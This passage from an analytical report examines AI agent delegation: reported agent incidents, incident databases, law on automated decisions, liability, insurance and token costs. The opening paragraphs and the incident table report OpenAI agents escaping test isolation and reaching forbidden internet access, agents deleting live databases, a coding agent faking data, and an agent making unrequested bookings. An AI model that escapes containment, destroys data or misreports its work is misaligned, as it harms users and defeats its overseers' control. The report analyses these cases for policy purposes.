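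One of OpenAI's teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant these warnings were. They closed the known gaps and resumed testing, and within days the agents had found other ways out. After the full incident came to light, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training runs, isolated its tests more strictly and increased its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California has since sued the company.

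### Four kinds of failure

The causes of these six cases call for different remedies, though newspapers may describe them all as AI failures. An agent that makes mistakes needs better testing or a better model. If an agent has too many permissions, the company can remove some without changing the model. A bad business decision, such as cutting staff before measuring how many calls the bot could handle, can do damage even if the AI works as designed.

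Outsiders can also attack an agent or trick its user. In early 2026, malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an agent system, reportedly stole users' credentials (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Vetting add-ons and keeping passwords out of the agent's reach would help prevent such thefts, but making the agent more accurate would do little.

| Case | Main cause | Effect on delegation |
|---|---|---|
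| Replit | Agent error, with excessive permissions | Tighter technical limits; the agent stayed on sale |
| PocketOS | Agent error, with excessive permissions | Unclear |
| AWS | Excessive permissions; agent error disputed | More human approval, while managers pushed for wider use |
| Commonwealth Bank | Business judgement | Job cuts reversed; no announced withdrawal of the bot |
| Klarna | Business judgement | Access to a person guaranteed; the AI's workload grew |
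| OpenAI | Agents exceeding their limits, with weak isolation | One model locked away, training delayed, tighter limits |

For Hugging Face, the OpenAI incident was an attack from outside, and limits on its own agents wouldn't have prevented it.

None of the six companies is known to have given up agents or AI customer service. The most common response was to keep the AI but restrict what it could access or make sure a person was available. But these six cases are prominent, and a small firm that stopped using an agent after a failure would probably not make the news.

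### What incident counts can show

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to AI Index figures cited by RockCyber. This 55% rise is weak evidence about agents, because only seven of the 109 records that Atherton reviewed from February to April 2026 concerned agents or similar tools going wrong in ordinary work. The largest group, with 22 records, was scams and consumer fraud using faked media.

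The counts also depend on how thoroughly people search. Atherton explains that many of the 109 events happened in earlier years, and that recent searches of Balkan news sources added previously missed cases. Booth (2026) describes the database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, so its totals rise when journalists take more interest in AI, even if nothing else changes.

The media favour failures that are sudden and easy to describe. Four of the seven agent records concern deleted data, including one user's 15 years of family photos. An agent that wrongly refused one refund in 50 for a year might cost its customers more, but would be less likely to make the news. Companies also have little reason to publicise mistakes they caught. The public rarely hears of complaints like those in PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026), in which employees told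 Meta that its personal agent had taken actions they hadn't requested.

Reports can also blame AI too readily. In October 2026 a finished season of a Swedish television series disappeared weeks before its premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays a newspaper's claim, attributed to its sources, that an agent with server access had deleted it. According to Utley's *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*, the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", and its programme director said AI wasn't responsible. The public evidence doesn't establish which account is correct.

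Several large organisations had computer outages within a week in November. Most came from system upgrades that went wrong, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, although many people on social media had suspected rogue AI. AI contributed indirectly by finding security flaws faster than before. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, describes staff rushing to fix those flaws and sometimes breaking systems in the process, which can happen even when no agent has been given any authority.

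Even a confirmed case can have an inaccurate record. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for classifying the event as an incident, although Lemkin got his data back.

Companies that sell security and monitoring tools have made their own counts. StackGen found at least nine documented cases since 2025 in which agents wiped data or destroyed live systems, Channel Dive reports. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved. Cyera's definition is broader, which may explain much of the difference. Surveys give far higher figures, such as EY's finding that 99% of organisations had an issue or near miss, because they include problems too small to make the news.

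Like the survey figures, these totals aren't error rates. If reported incidents rose by 55% in a year when agent use tripled, reported incidents per task would have fallen by almost half. The databases are useful for learning how agents fail, but they can't show whether agents are becoming more or less reliable.

### Whether failures slow delegation

American banks provide the clearest evidence that one company's accident can change how others delegate. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that after the OpenAI incident several banks set up teams to examine their own agents. Some now restrict which systems agents can access and how long they can run, and keep passwords and activity records where agents can't reach them. No bank had been hit, according to the full report in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent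 controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*.

The banks kept using agents. All the major US banks have them in areas such as payments and wealth management, and some are testing backup processes for work such as loan processing and fraud detection, in case they have to shut an agent down. One source said the incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. Agents had less latitude in some places, and banks may have adopted newer models later, but there is no sign that banks returned the work to people. The report relies mostly on anonymous sources and gives no figures on how much work agents did before and after the incident.

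Broader data also suggest that failures haven't stopped the spread of agents. McKinsey's survey found that more large organisations were scaling agents in mid-2026 than a year earlier. The AWS and PocketOS cases occurred during that year, and the increase might have been larger without them. EY's survey can't show whether problems deter companies, because it would have missed any that had stopped using agents.

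A better test would compare companies that had a serious failure with similar ones that didn't, and follow both groups' permission settings for a year. Without such a study, we can't rule out that failures slow delegation modestly.

The review rule from earlier helps explain why companies respond with technical limits. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of deleting a database, at a cost of $500,000. A $10 review that catches 40% of such errors would prevent an average of $20 in losses per task, so it is worth doing. If the company responds to a deletion by keeping separate backups, and this cuts the cost of another deletion to $5,000, the same review prevents an average of only 20 cents in losses per task. The company therefore has less reason to pay for human review than it had before the accident.

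A failure can therefore lead to agents getting more latitude in the long run, within narrower technical limits. This works only when a company can contain or reverse the damage. Backups can restore a database, but they don't help a customer who has already missed a flight because the rental firm couldn't find her booking.

### Two earlier accidents with machines

Long before language models existed, companies let machines make fast decisions that could lose a lot of money. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, started using new trading software. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, later found that a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers, where an obsolete function was still in place. While processing 212 customer orders, the system sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than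 $460 million.

The software had no limit to stop it once Knight had taken on more than it could afford. Staff had also received 97 automated emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Investors rescued Knight within a week with about $400 million, and that December it agreed to merge with a competitor, Getco. The regulator fined Knight $12 million but didn't suspend automated trading, and other firms kept using it.

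On 24 October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, after one accident in San Francisco. On 2 October, a human driver had hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The state cited safety and said that Cruise had misrepresented information about its technology. The state's motor vehicle department said that Cruise hadn't initially shown it the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

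Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and General Motors ended its funding for the taxi service in December 2024. For a while, far fewer driverless taxis ran on American roads. But Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept its permits, and its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to about 150,000 that October.

Both accidents effectively ended an independent business. Knight couldn't absorb the financial loss. Cruise had a wealthy owner, but it lost the trust of the regulator whose permit it needed. A software company whose agent deletes data is more like Knight, and can probably continue if the loss is small enough. An AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah is more like Cruise, because it depends on the state's approval, and one badly handled injury might end the programme.

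Neither accident stopped the rest of the industry, partly because competitors didn't share the faulty system. Knight's rivals ran their own software, and Waymo could point to its own safety record. But many companies' agents run on the same few models, so a serious fault in one model could affect thousands of companies at once. That makes an industry-wide pause more plausible than it was for trading software or driverless taxis, although a vendor could also repair or withdraw the model for all its customers at the same time.

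## Law, liability and insurance

Two kinds of law affect how much authority a company gives an AI agent. The first restricts which decisions the company may leave to software or requires the company to offer human review. The second, liability law, determines who pays when the agent makes a mistake. It influences delegation without forbidding it, by changing how much an error costs the company and therefore whether reviewing the agent's work is worth the money.

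The restrictions mostly concern decisions that can seriously affect a person, such as those about loans, jobs and benefits. They would rarely apply to a shop's agent that refuses a $60 refund.

### Which decisions the law restricts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

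In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later draft from the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

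Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026 the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has let companies automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell people about each decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

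The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Vendors must design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except in some uses of remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match.

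These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for uses such as credit assessment is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Act exempts most systems already in use on the starting date until their design changes significantly, so the delay will probably leave more systems exempt.

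California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions in areas such as lending, housing and work. Businesses must tell people before using the technology, explain on request how they used it, and let people either opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But the state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so much bank lending falls outside these rules.

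Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. LawFuel reports that a federal court froze its enforcement after the AI company xAI challenged it. In May 2026, the state replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which drops the old law's general duty of care and annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

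The rules differ in whether a company can avoid them by having a person approve what the agent proposes.

| Rule | Does human approval take a decision outside the rule? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the person has real influence | In force since 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | In force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No | Start in December 2027 |
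| California's rules | Yes, if the person understands and analyses the output and can change the decision | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's law | No, if the output still materially influences the decision | Starts on 1 January 2027, unless delayed |

### A refused loan in the EU and in Colorado

Suppose a woman in Germany applies online for a €10,000 loan. The lender's AI agent checks her documents, obtains her credit score and rejects her application within a minute, without anyone at the lender looking at the case.

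The lender first has to establish that it may leave this decision to an agent. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers, so the lender needs one of the article's exceptions. It would probably rely on the contract or on the applicant's consent. The contract exception requires the automated decision to be "necessary" for the contract. Whether it applies here is uncertain, because regulators have read that word narrowly and a person could have made the decision instead. The Commission's proposal would have removed that doubt.

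Under new EU consumer credit rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a lender that uses automated processing to assess an application and refuses it must tell the applicant without delay. It must also tell them that it used automated processing, that they can have a person assess their case, and how they can contest the result. These rights apply even if an employee also took part in the assessment.

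A loan applicant refused by an AI system can ask why. Under a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the lender must explain, in an intelligible way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and a mathematical formula isn't enough. She can then put her case to an employee and ask for a review. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require the lender to have trained people overseeing the system, unless the system is exempt because it was already in use.

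Now suppose the applicant lives in Colorado, wants $10,000 and applies in January 2027. The lender needs no exception, because Colorado doesn't restrict automated refusals as such. The lender must still give notice that it uses the technology, which it can do with a prominent link near the application form.

After the refusal, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the agent's role in plain language, and to explain the applicant's rights. Federal law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and the lender can combine the two notices if the result meets both sets of requirements. The applicant can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review, but the lender has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

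If the lender ignores all this, she can't sue under the new law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 the lender will usually have 60 days to correct any fixable violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and less than half a full-time post for the work in the first year, so the attorney general is unlikely to examine many individual refusals.

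The two applicants have similar rights to an explanation and a human review. The main difference is that the German lender needs a legal basis for letting the agent decide at all.

### When a human signature changes little

A company can try to avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by having a person sign each one. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide to UK practice, points out that human review both determines whether a decision is solely automated and is itself a safeguard, and says it must be more than a token gesture. But a company that treats a quick signature as meaningful involvement may conclude that it doesn't owe people the safeguards for automated decisions. An applicant could then get fewer rights than if nobody had signed.

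Something like this seems to have happened in hiring, where recruiters kept the formal authority to choose candidates while much of the real authority moved to the software. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, examined employers that used automated recruitment tools and found in *Recruitment rewired* that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the employers often described the tools as decision support, but in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement.

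Courts and legislators have tried to stop companies from avoiding rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. Colorado's law covers any output that materially influences a decision, even if a person signs off on it. The law also defines meaningful human review as review by a trained person who can override the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output".

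That standard is hard to enforce because a regulator can check whether a reviewer had training and access to the file, but can't easily check whether she thought about the case. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and the experiments with planted errors showed that even careful reviewers miss many errors.

The timing of a review also affects how thorough it can be. Suppose an agent proposes 300 loan refusals a day. A clerk who spends a minute on each before signing it needs five hours a day, while examining every file properly, at 20 minutes each, would take 100 hours. If the agent instead refuses the loans itself and 5% of applicants ask for a review, the clerk can properly examine all 15 of those files in the same five hours.

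An agent can therefore have a good deal of latitude even when people have a right of appeal, and that right may protect them better than compulsory sign-off. But the people who appeal aren't always the ones the agent treated wrongly. An applicant who doesn't know that the agent misread her income has no particular reason to appeal, so the lender would still need to check a random sample of the refusals that weren't appealed.

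### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

Software can't own property or be sued, so an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. For decades, contract law has instead attributed a program's actions to whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed their actions. A company that lets an agent place orders normally can't get out of a bad order by showing that no employee approved it.

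A contract made by software can be binding even when the price is absurd. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led automated systems to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the customer who had profited sued. Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the trading software. That approach may work less well for an agent based on a language model, because its developers can't foresee most of what it will do.

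In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

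In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer about a discount. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot had no authority to grant the discount, but the airline still had to pay, so keeping the final decision with a person doesn't remove a company's liability for what its agent tells customers.

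The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. However, the directive covers only injury and death, damage to private property, and loss of data not used professionally.

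The directive would do little in most of the cases described so far. The woman who was refused a loan suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover, though she could seek compensation under the GDPR if the lender broke its rules. PocketOS lost business data, so it couldn't have used the directive either. The directive matters more when an AI system recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves much of the law on financial losses to individual member states.

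Under a new Colorado law, if a loan refusal breaks existing anti-discrimination law, courts must divide the fault between the lender and the software's developer. The new law also largely voids contract terms that make one of them cover damages for the other's discrimination. A developer therefore can't use its standard terms to pass the whole risk to customers who use the product as intended.

Liability encourages careful delegation only if the people harmed claim compensation. Suppose an agent errs in 2% of cases and each error costs a customer $60, but only one customer in 20 claims the money back. A review that costs 40 cents per case and catches 40% of errors would save customers an average of 48 cents per case, but it would save the company only 2.4 cents. The review is worthwhile overall, but the company has no financial reason to pay for it unless it also fears losing customers.

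Singapore relies on guidance and existing liability rather than new restrictions on agents. It launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added advice on multi-agent systems and on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. A court might still treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

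International agreements place few direct duties on companies. The OECD's AI principles are voluntary, and the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention binds the states that ratify it, but those states can choose how to apply it to businesses. Neither would by itself require a lender to have a person review a decision to refuse a loan.

### What insurers will cover

A company can pass some of its liability to an insurer. Older policies often didn't mention AI, which left it unclear whether they covered an agent's mistakes. Insurers have begun to exclude such mistakes explicitly. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect professionals and directors.

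Many companies use the same models, which is one reason for insurers to be cautious. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is below 1 in 500. But if all the losses come from one fault in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year.

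Other insurers have started selling cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. It might pay out if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%, but wouldn't cover every mistake. A company needs a measured error rate to buy such a policy, so agents with narrow jobs are easier to insure.

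Insurance could slow delegation at some companies and speed it up at others. A company whose policy excludes AI bears the whole loss from an agent's error, so it has more reason to keep human review. A company with cover has less reason to, though its insurer may make review or a spending limit a condition of the policy. There is little public data on premiums and claims, so it's too early to tell which effect is larger.

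### Whether regulation slows delegation

Most of the new rules can't have had much direct effect yet, because the AI Act's high-risk duties, California's rules and Colorado's law had not started to apply by early December 2026. Companies may have held back in anticipation, but Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, is more likely to have slowed delegation.

Europeans use AI at work less than Americans do, but regulation may not be the main reason. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of workers in the US and six European countries, found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of Europeans. Differences in the workforce, industries and firm sizes accounted for 55% of the average gap over two rounds of the survey, or 6.1 of 10.9 percentage points. Those differences and whether employers encouraged staff to use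 AI together accounted for nearly all of it.

This doesn't rule out an effect of regulation, because the analysis doesn't measure regulation. An employer might discourage AI use because its lawyers fear a fine, and the effect of regulation would then appear as a lack of encouragement. The results are also correlations, and employers may encourage AI most where staff already want to use it.

Comparisons within Europe make a large effect of regulation seem less likely. Swedish and Italian firms are subject to the same GDPR, yet Sweden's gap with the US disappeared once the researchers adjusted for its workforce and firms. In 2025, 9% of Swedish firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 7% of American firms, though the European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. The UK had the highest share of workers using AI of the six European countries, at 36%, but the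 UK's looser rules can't be the reason because they took effect three days after the worker survey ended.

The bigger limitation is that the study measures use of AI rather than the authority delegated to it. Article 22 may well stop a lender from letting an agent refuse loans, but the survey wouldn't detect that restriction, because employees could still draft emails with a chatbot.

British data come closer to measuring decision rights. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of the large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. In finance, 75% of firms used AI and 55% of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of applications were fully autonomous. The old, stricter law still applied and may have kept these figures low. They could also be low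 because lenders found review worth its cost, or because firms labelled automated decisions as decision support, as many employers did.

Some businesses and regulators argue that clear rules speed up delegation. A lender may wait until it knows what the rules require and can estimate the cost of complying. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly for this reason. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Utah's prescription trial and Garfield AI also show that a regulator's permission can let an AI system do work that would otherwise be legally doubtful.

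The survey evidence for this argument is weak. The ICO cites a survey by ANS, a technology services company, in which 34% of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI. Managers could give that answer because the rules are unclear or because they are clear but expensive to follow, and better guidance from a regulator would lead them to delegate more only in the first case.

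Comparing the UK with the EU could show whether legal restrictions slow delegation, because their rules on automated decisions were nearly identical until the UK relaxed its own in February 2026. Researchers could measure the share of loan applications that lenders in each place settle without prior human review, before and after that date. If the share rises faster in the UK, the old restriction probably did slow delegation. A rise that began only after the ICO's final guidance came out would instead support the argument that unclear rules slowed it.

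## Costs, computing supply and financial returns

Even where the law allows an agent to make decisions, a company has to find the agent worth paying for. Vendors usually charge by the token, and this charge is the most visible cost of delegating a task. It can also be one of the smallest, because the company pays for human review, integration and fixing mistakes as well.

### What a delegated task costs

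Suppose a large shop wants to update the buying guides for its 1,000 product lines, and an editor would need four hours for each. Editors earn about $37 an hour in the wage data that Anthropic uses, so paying an editor to update one guide would cost about $148.

The shop could use Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. An agent rereads much of its material at every step, so it might read 2 million tokens and write 50,000. That would cost $9, with $8 for input and $1 for output, before any discount for repeated input.

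Now suppose half of the agent's attempts contain a mistake. The editor reviews each attempt for 15 minutes and catches 40% of the bad ones, roughly the rate in the experiments with planted errors. She accepts 80% of attempts (all the good ones and 60% of the bad ones), so a guide takes 1.25 attempts on average. But 37.5% of the guides she accepts still contain a mistake. If each mistake costs the shop $200 to fix later, that adds an average of $75 per guide. Connecting the agent to the shop's systems costs $5,000, or $5 per guide.

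| Cost per guide | 50% of attempts correct | 90% of attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the first attempt | $9 | $9 |
| Tokens for further attempts | $2 | Under $1 |
| Human review | $12 | $10 |
| Mistakes the editor misses | $75 | $13 |
| Integration | $5 | $5 |
| Total | $103 | $37 |

Assuming the editor would make no mistakes, the agent is cheaper than she is at a 50% success rate but not below about 30%. Tokens account for only about a ninth of the $103 cost per guide, so making them 13 times cheaper would save $10, while raising the success rate to 90% would save $66. At 90%, the shop could also save slightly more by no longer reviewing the guides, which would cut the cost to $34. Better reliability can therefore lead a company to give an agent more autonomy as well as more work.

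Integration costs matter most for jobs that are rarely done. A shop with only 50 guides would pay $100 per guide to connect the agent, so it should leave the work to the editor.

More valuable work also tends to use more tokens. Marketing managers earn about $80 an hour, roughly twice as much as editors, and Anthropic found that conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks. The cost of tokens is therefore a similar fraction of the wage in both occupations. There are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens. Token prices are therefore unlikely to slow the delegation of pharmacists' work to agents.

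Agents can also be cheaper than people on small budgets but more expensive on large ones. METR (2026) measured this using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then had agents work on the same problem and estimated the budget above which people would achieve more than agents for the same money.

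The answer ranged from $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. Two older models scored zero because their apparent gains were statistical noise. The best models found real improvements early but then made less and less progress, so the company running such a contest would do better to spend further money on people. In most runs, computing for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, which token charges alone would not include. The estimate of human cost relies heavily on interviews with two contributors. The agents also worked without human help, and a person and an agent working together might do better than either alone. Stronger models have come out since, but a company that judges an agent by its first cheap successes may still overestimate how much more progress it will get for another $10,000.

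### Why spending rises while prices fall

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of a difficult science exam. In early 2025, one of OpenAI's models could score 75% on it at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could match that score for a small fraction of a cent per question.

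The estimate comes from five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. As Xataka points out, developers can tune models to do well on such tests without improving them as much for real work, so the cost of using AI for ordinary office tasks may have fallen more slowly.

A company would get the full saving only if it kept doing the same tasks and always switched to the cheapest model that could do them. Many companies move to better models instead. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between 20 April and 22 November 2026, the average business user's weekly requests to its most advanced reasoning models rose 3.5-fold, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold.

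Agents also use far more tokens than chatbots. A standard chat may take a few thousand, while an agent's task can take hundreds of thousands or millions, according to Business Today's *Cisco to roll out AI agents to all 90,000 employees from August*. A company that replaced a 5,000-token chat with a 500,000-token task would pay ten times as much even if the price per token fell by 90%. Tinkoff and colleagues describe this happening across companies, with token use growing faster than prices have fallen.

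Higher spending on agents can mean that they have become more useful, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper and better. It can also mean waste, and total spending alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Who limits their use, and who doesn't

In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, about one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The share was highest in technology (25%) and finance (24%), and lowest in consumer goods and retail and in the public sector (12% each). The small group of organisations reporting the largest financial benefits from AI were about three times as likely as others to say cost had limited their use of coding agents.

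This suggests that cost mainly limits organisations that already delegate a lot. Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, told SiliconANGLE (*As agentic AI inference surges, tokenomics becomes the enterprise’s defining budget constraint*, 2026) that fewer than 1% of potential users were running agents at scale. Cisco sells network equipment to meet that demand, so Patel benefits if the potential market looks large. But if the figure is even roughly right, most organisations haven't yet used agents enough for the bill to matter, and the one-in-five figure could rise as they use agents more.

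Some companies now limit how much each employee can spend on AI. Apple capped its engineers' token spending at $200 a day and may reduce other employees' allowance to $25, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* had cited reports that some Apple engineers could spend up to $300. PMG, an advertising agency, limits spending to $50 a day, and staff who reach the limit more than once can get a larger budget or advice on using other models. At another agency, Roast, a cap led some employees to stop using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software could do.

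Sudden increases in token use also forced Cisco to take money from other engineering work to keep its agents running, according to a company blog post. Cisco now sells a tool for tracking such costs, and its own system for employees sends each request to the model that can handle it most efficiently.

A token cap limits how much work agents do, but not what they may decide. It can even encourage a team to use its tokens on the task itself instead of having a second agent check the work.

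At OpenAI, by contrast, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, the company reported in November 2026. That was up 62% in a month. In mid-August the figure had been just over $600, according to an earlier OpenAI report. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. The median is 12 times Apple's cap for engineers and comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days.

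The list price overstates what OpenAI pays to run its GPT models. Epoch AI guesses that the price is about twice the running cost, which would put the cost of the median researcher's use at about $1,200 a day. However, if computing power is scarce, the list price is a better measure of the cost, because OpenAI gives up the chance to sell that capacity to customers.

It is harder to tell whether the agents are worth their cost. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The trades were hypothetical, and the researchers don't pay for the agents themselves. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's budgets are also a poor guide to what ordinary companies will pay,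 because a researcher whose ideas might improve a model used by millions of people can justify spending that a shop's refund department can't.

Spending caps at individual companies may have little effect on total demand. SemiAnalysis estimates that the top 10% of customers by usage provide most of the revenue from models sold through APIs, and in mid-2026 it thought they were unlikely to cut back that year. It estimated that Meta was spending at least about $50,000 a year per employee at list prices, yet Meta accounted for only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's business.

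### Whether computing supply can keep up

The world's AI chips could run 4.6 times as many agent requests in mid-2026 as a year earlier, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, another Epoch AI study. Their peak computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because agents on long jobs need to keep a lot of text in memory, and new chips have more and faster memory. Li's measure assumes that each request adds about 1,000 tokens to 262,000 already stored, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

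The 4.6 figure comes from a model, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. When Epoch AI checked the model against real measurements for one chip, the chip handled about half the predicted load. This shortfall affects the growth rate less if older chips fall short by a similar proportion.

Growth in total agent capacity will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the total. The rapid growth came mainly from a switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the best of which have eight times the agent capacity of an older H200. The next generation should increase capacity per chip only about 2.2 times. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the raw computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep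 growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow about as fast.

Demand for computing power is not certain to outrun supply, even though the number of people using Codex grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Even fivefold growth every half-year would mean 25-fold growth in a year, but a new user doesn't necessarily need as much computing power as an existing one. Suppose 100 people each use 10 million tokens a month, and another 400 join who each use 1 million. The number of users has grown fivefold, but token use has grown only 1.4-fold. Token use can also grow without new users, because existing users can each use more. The median OpenAI researcher's use roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October.

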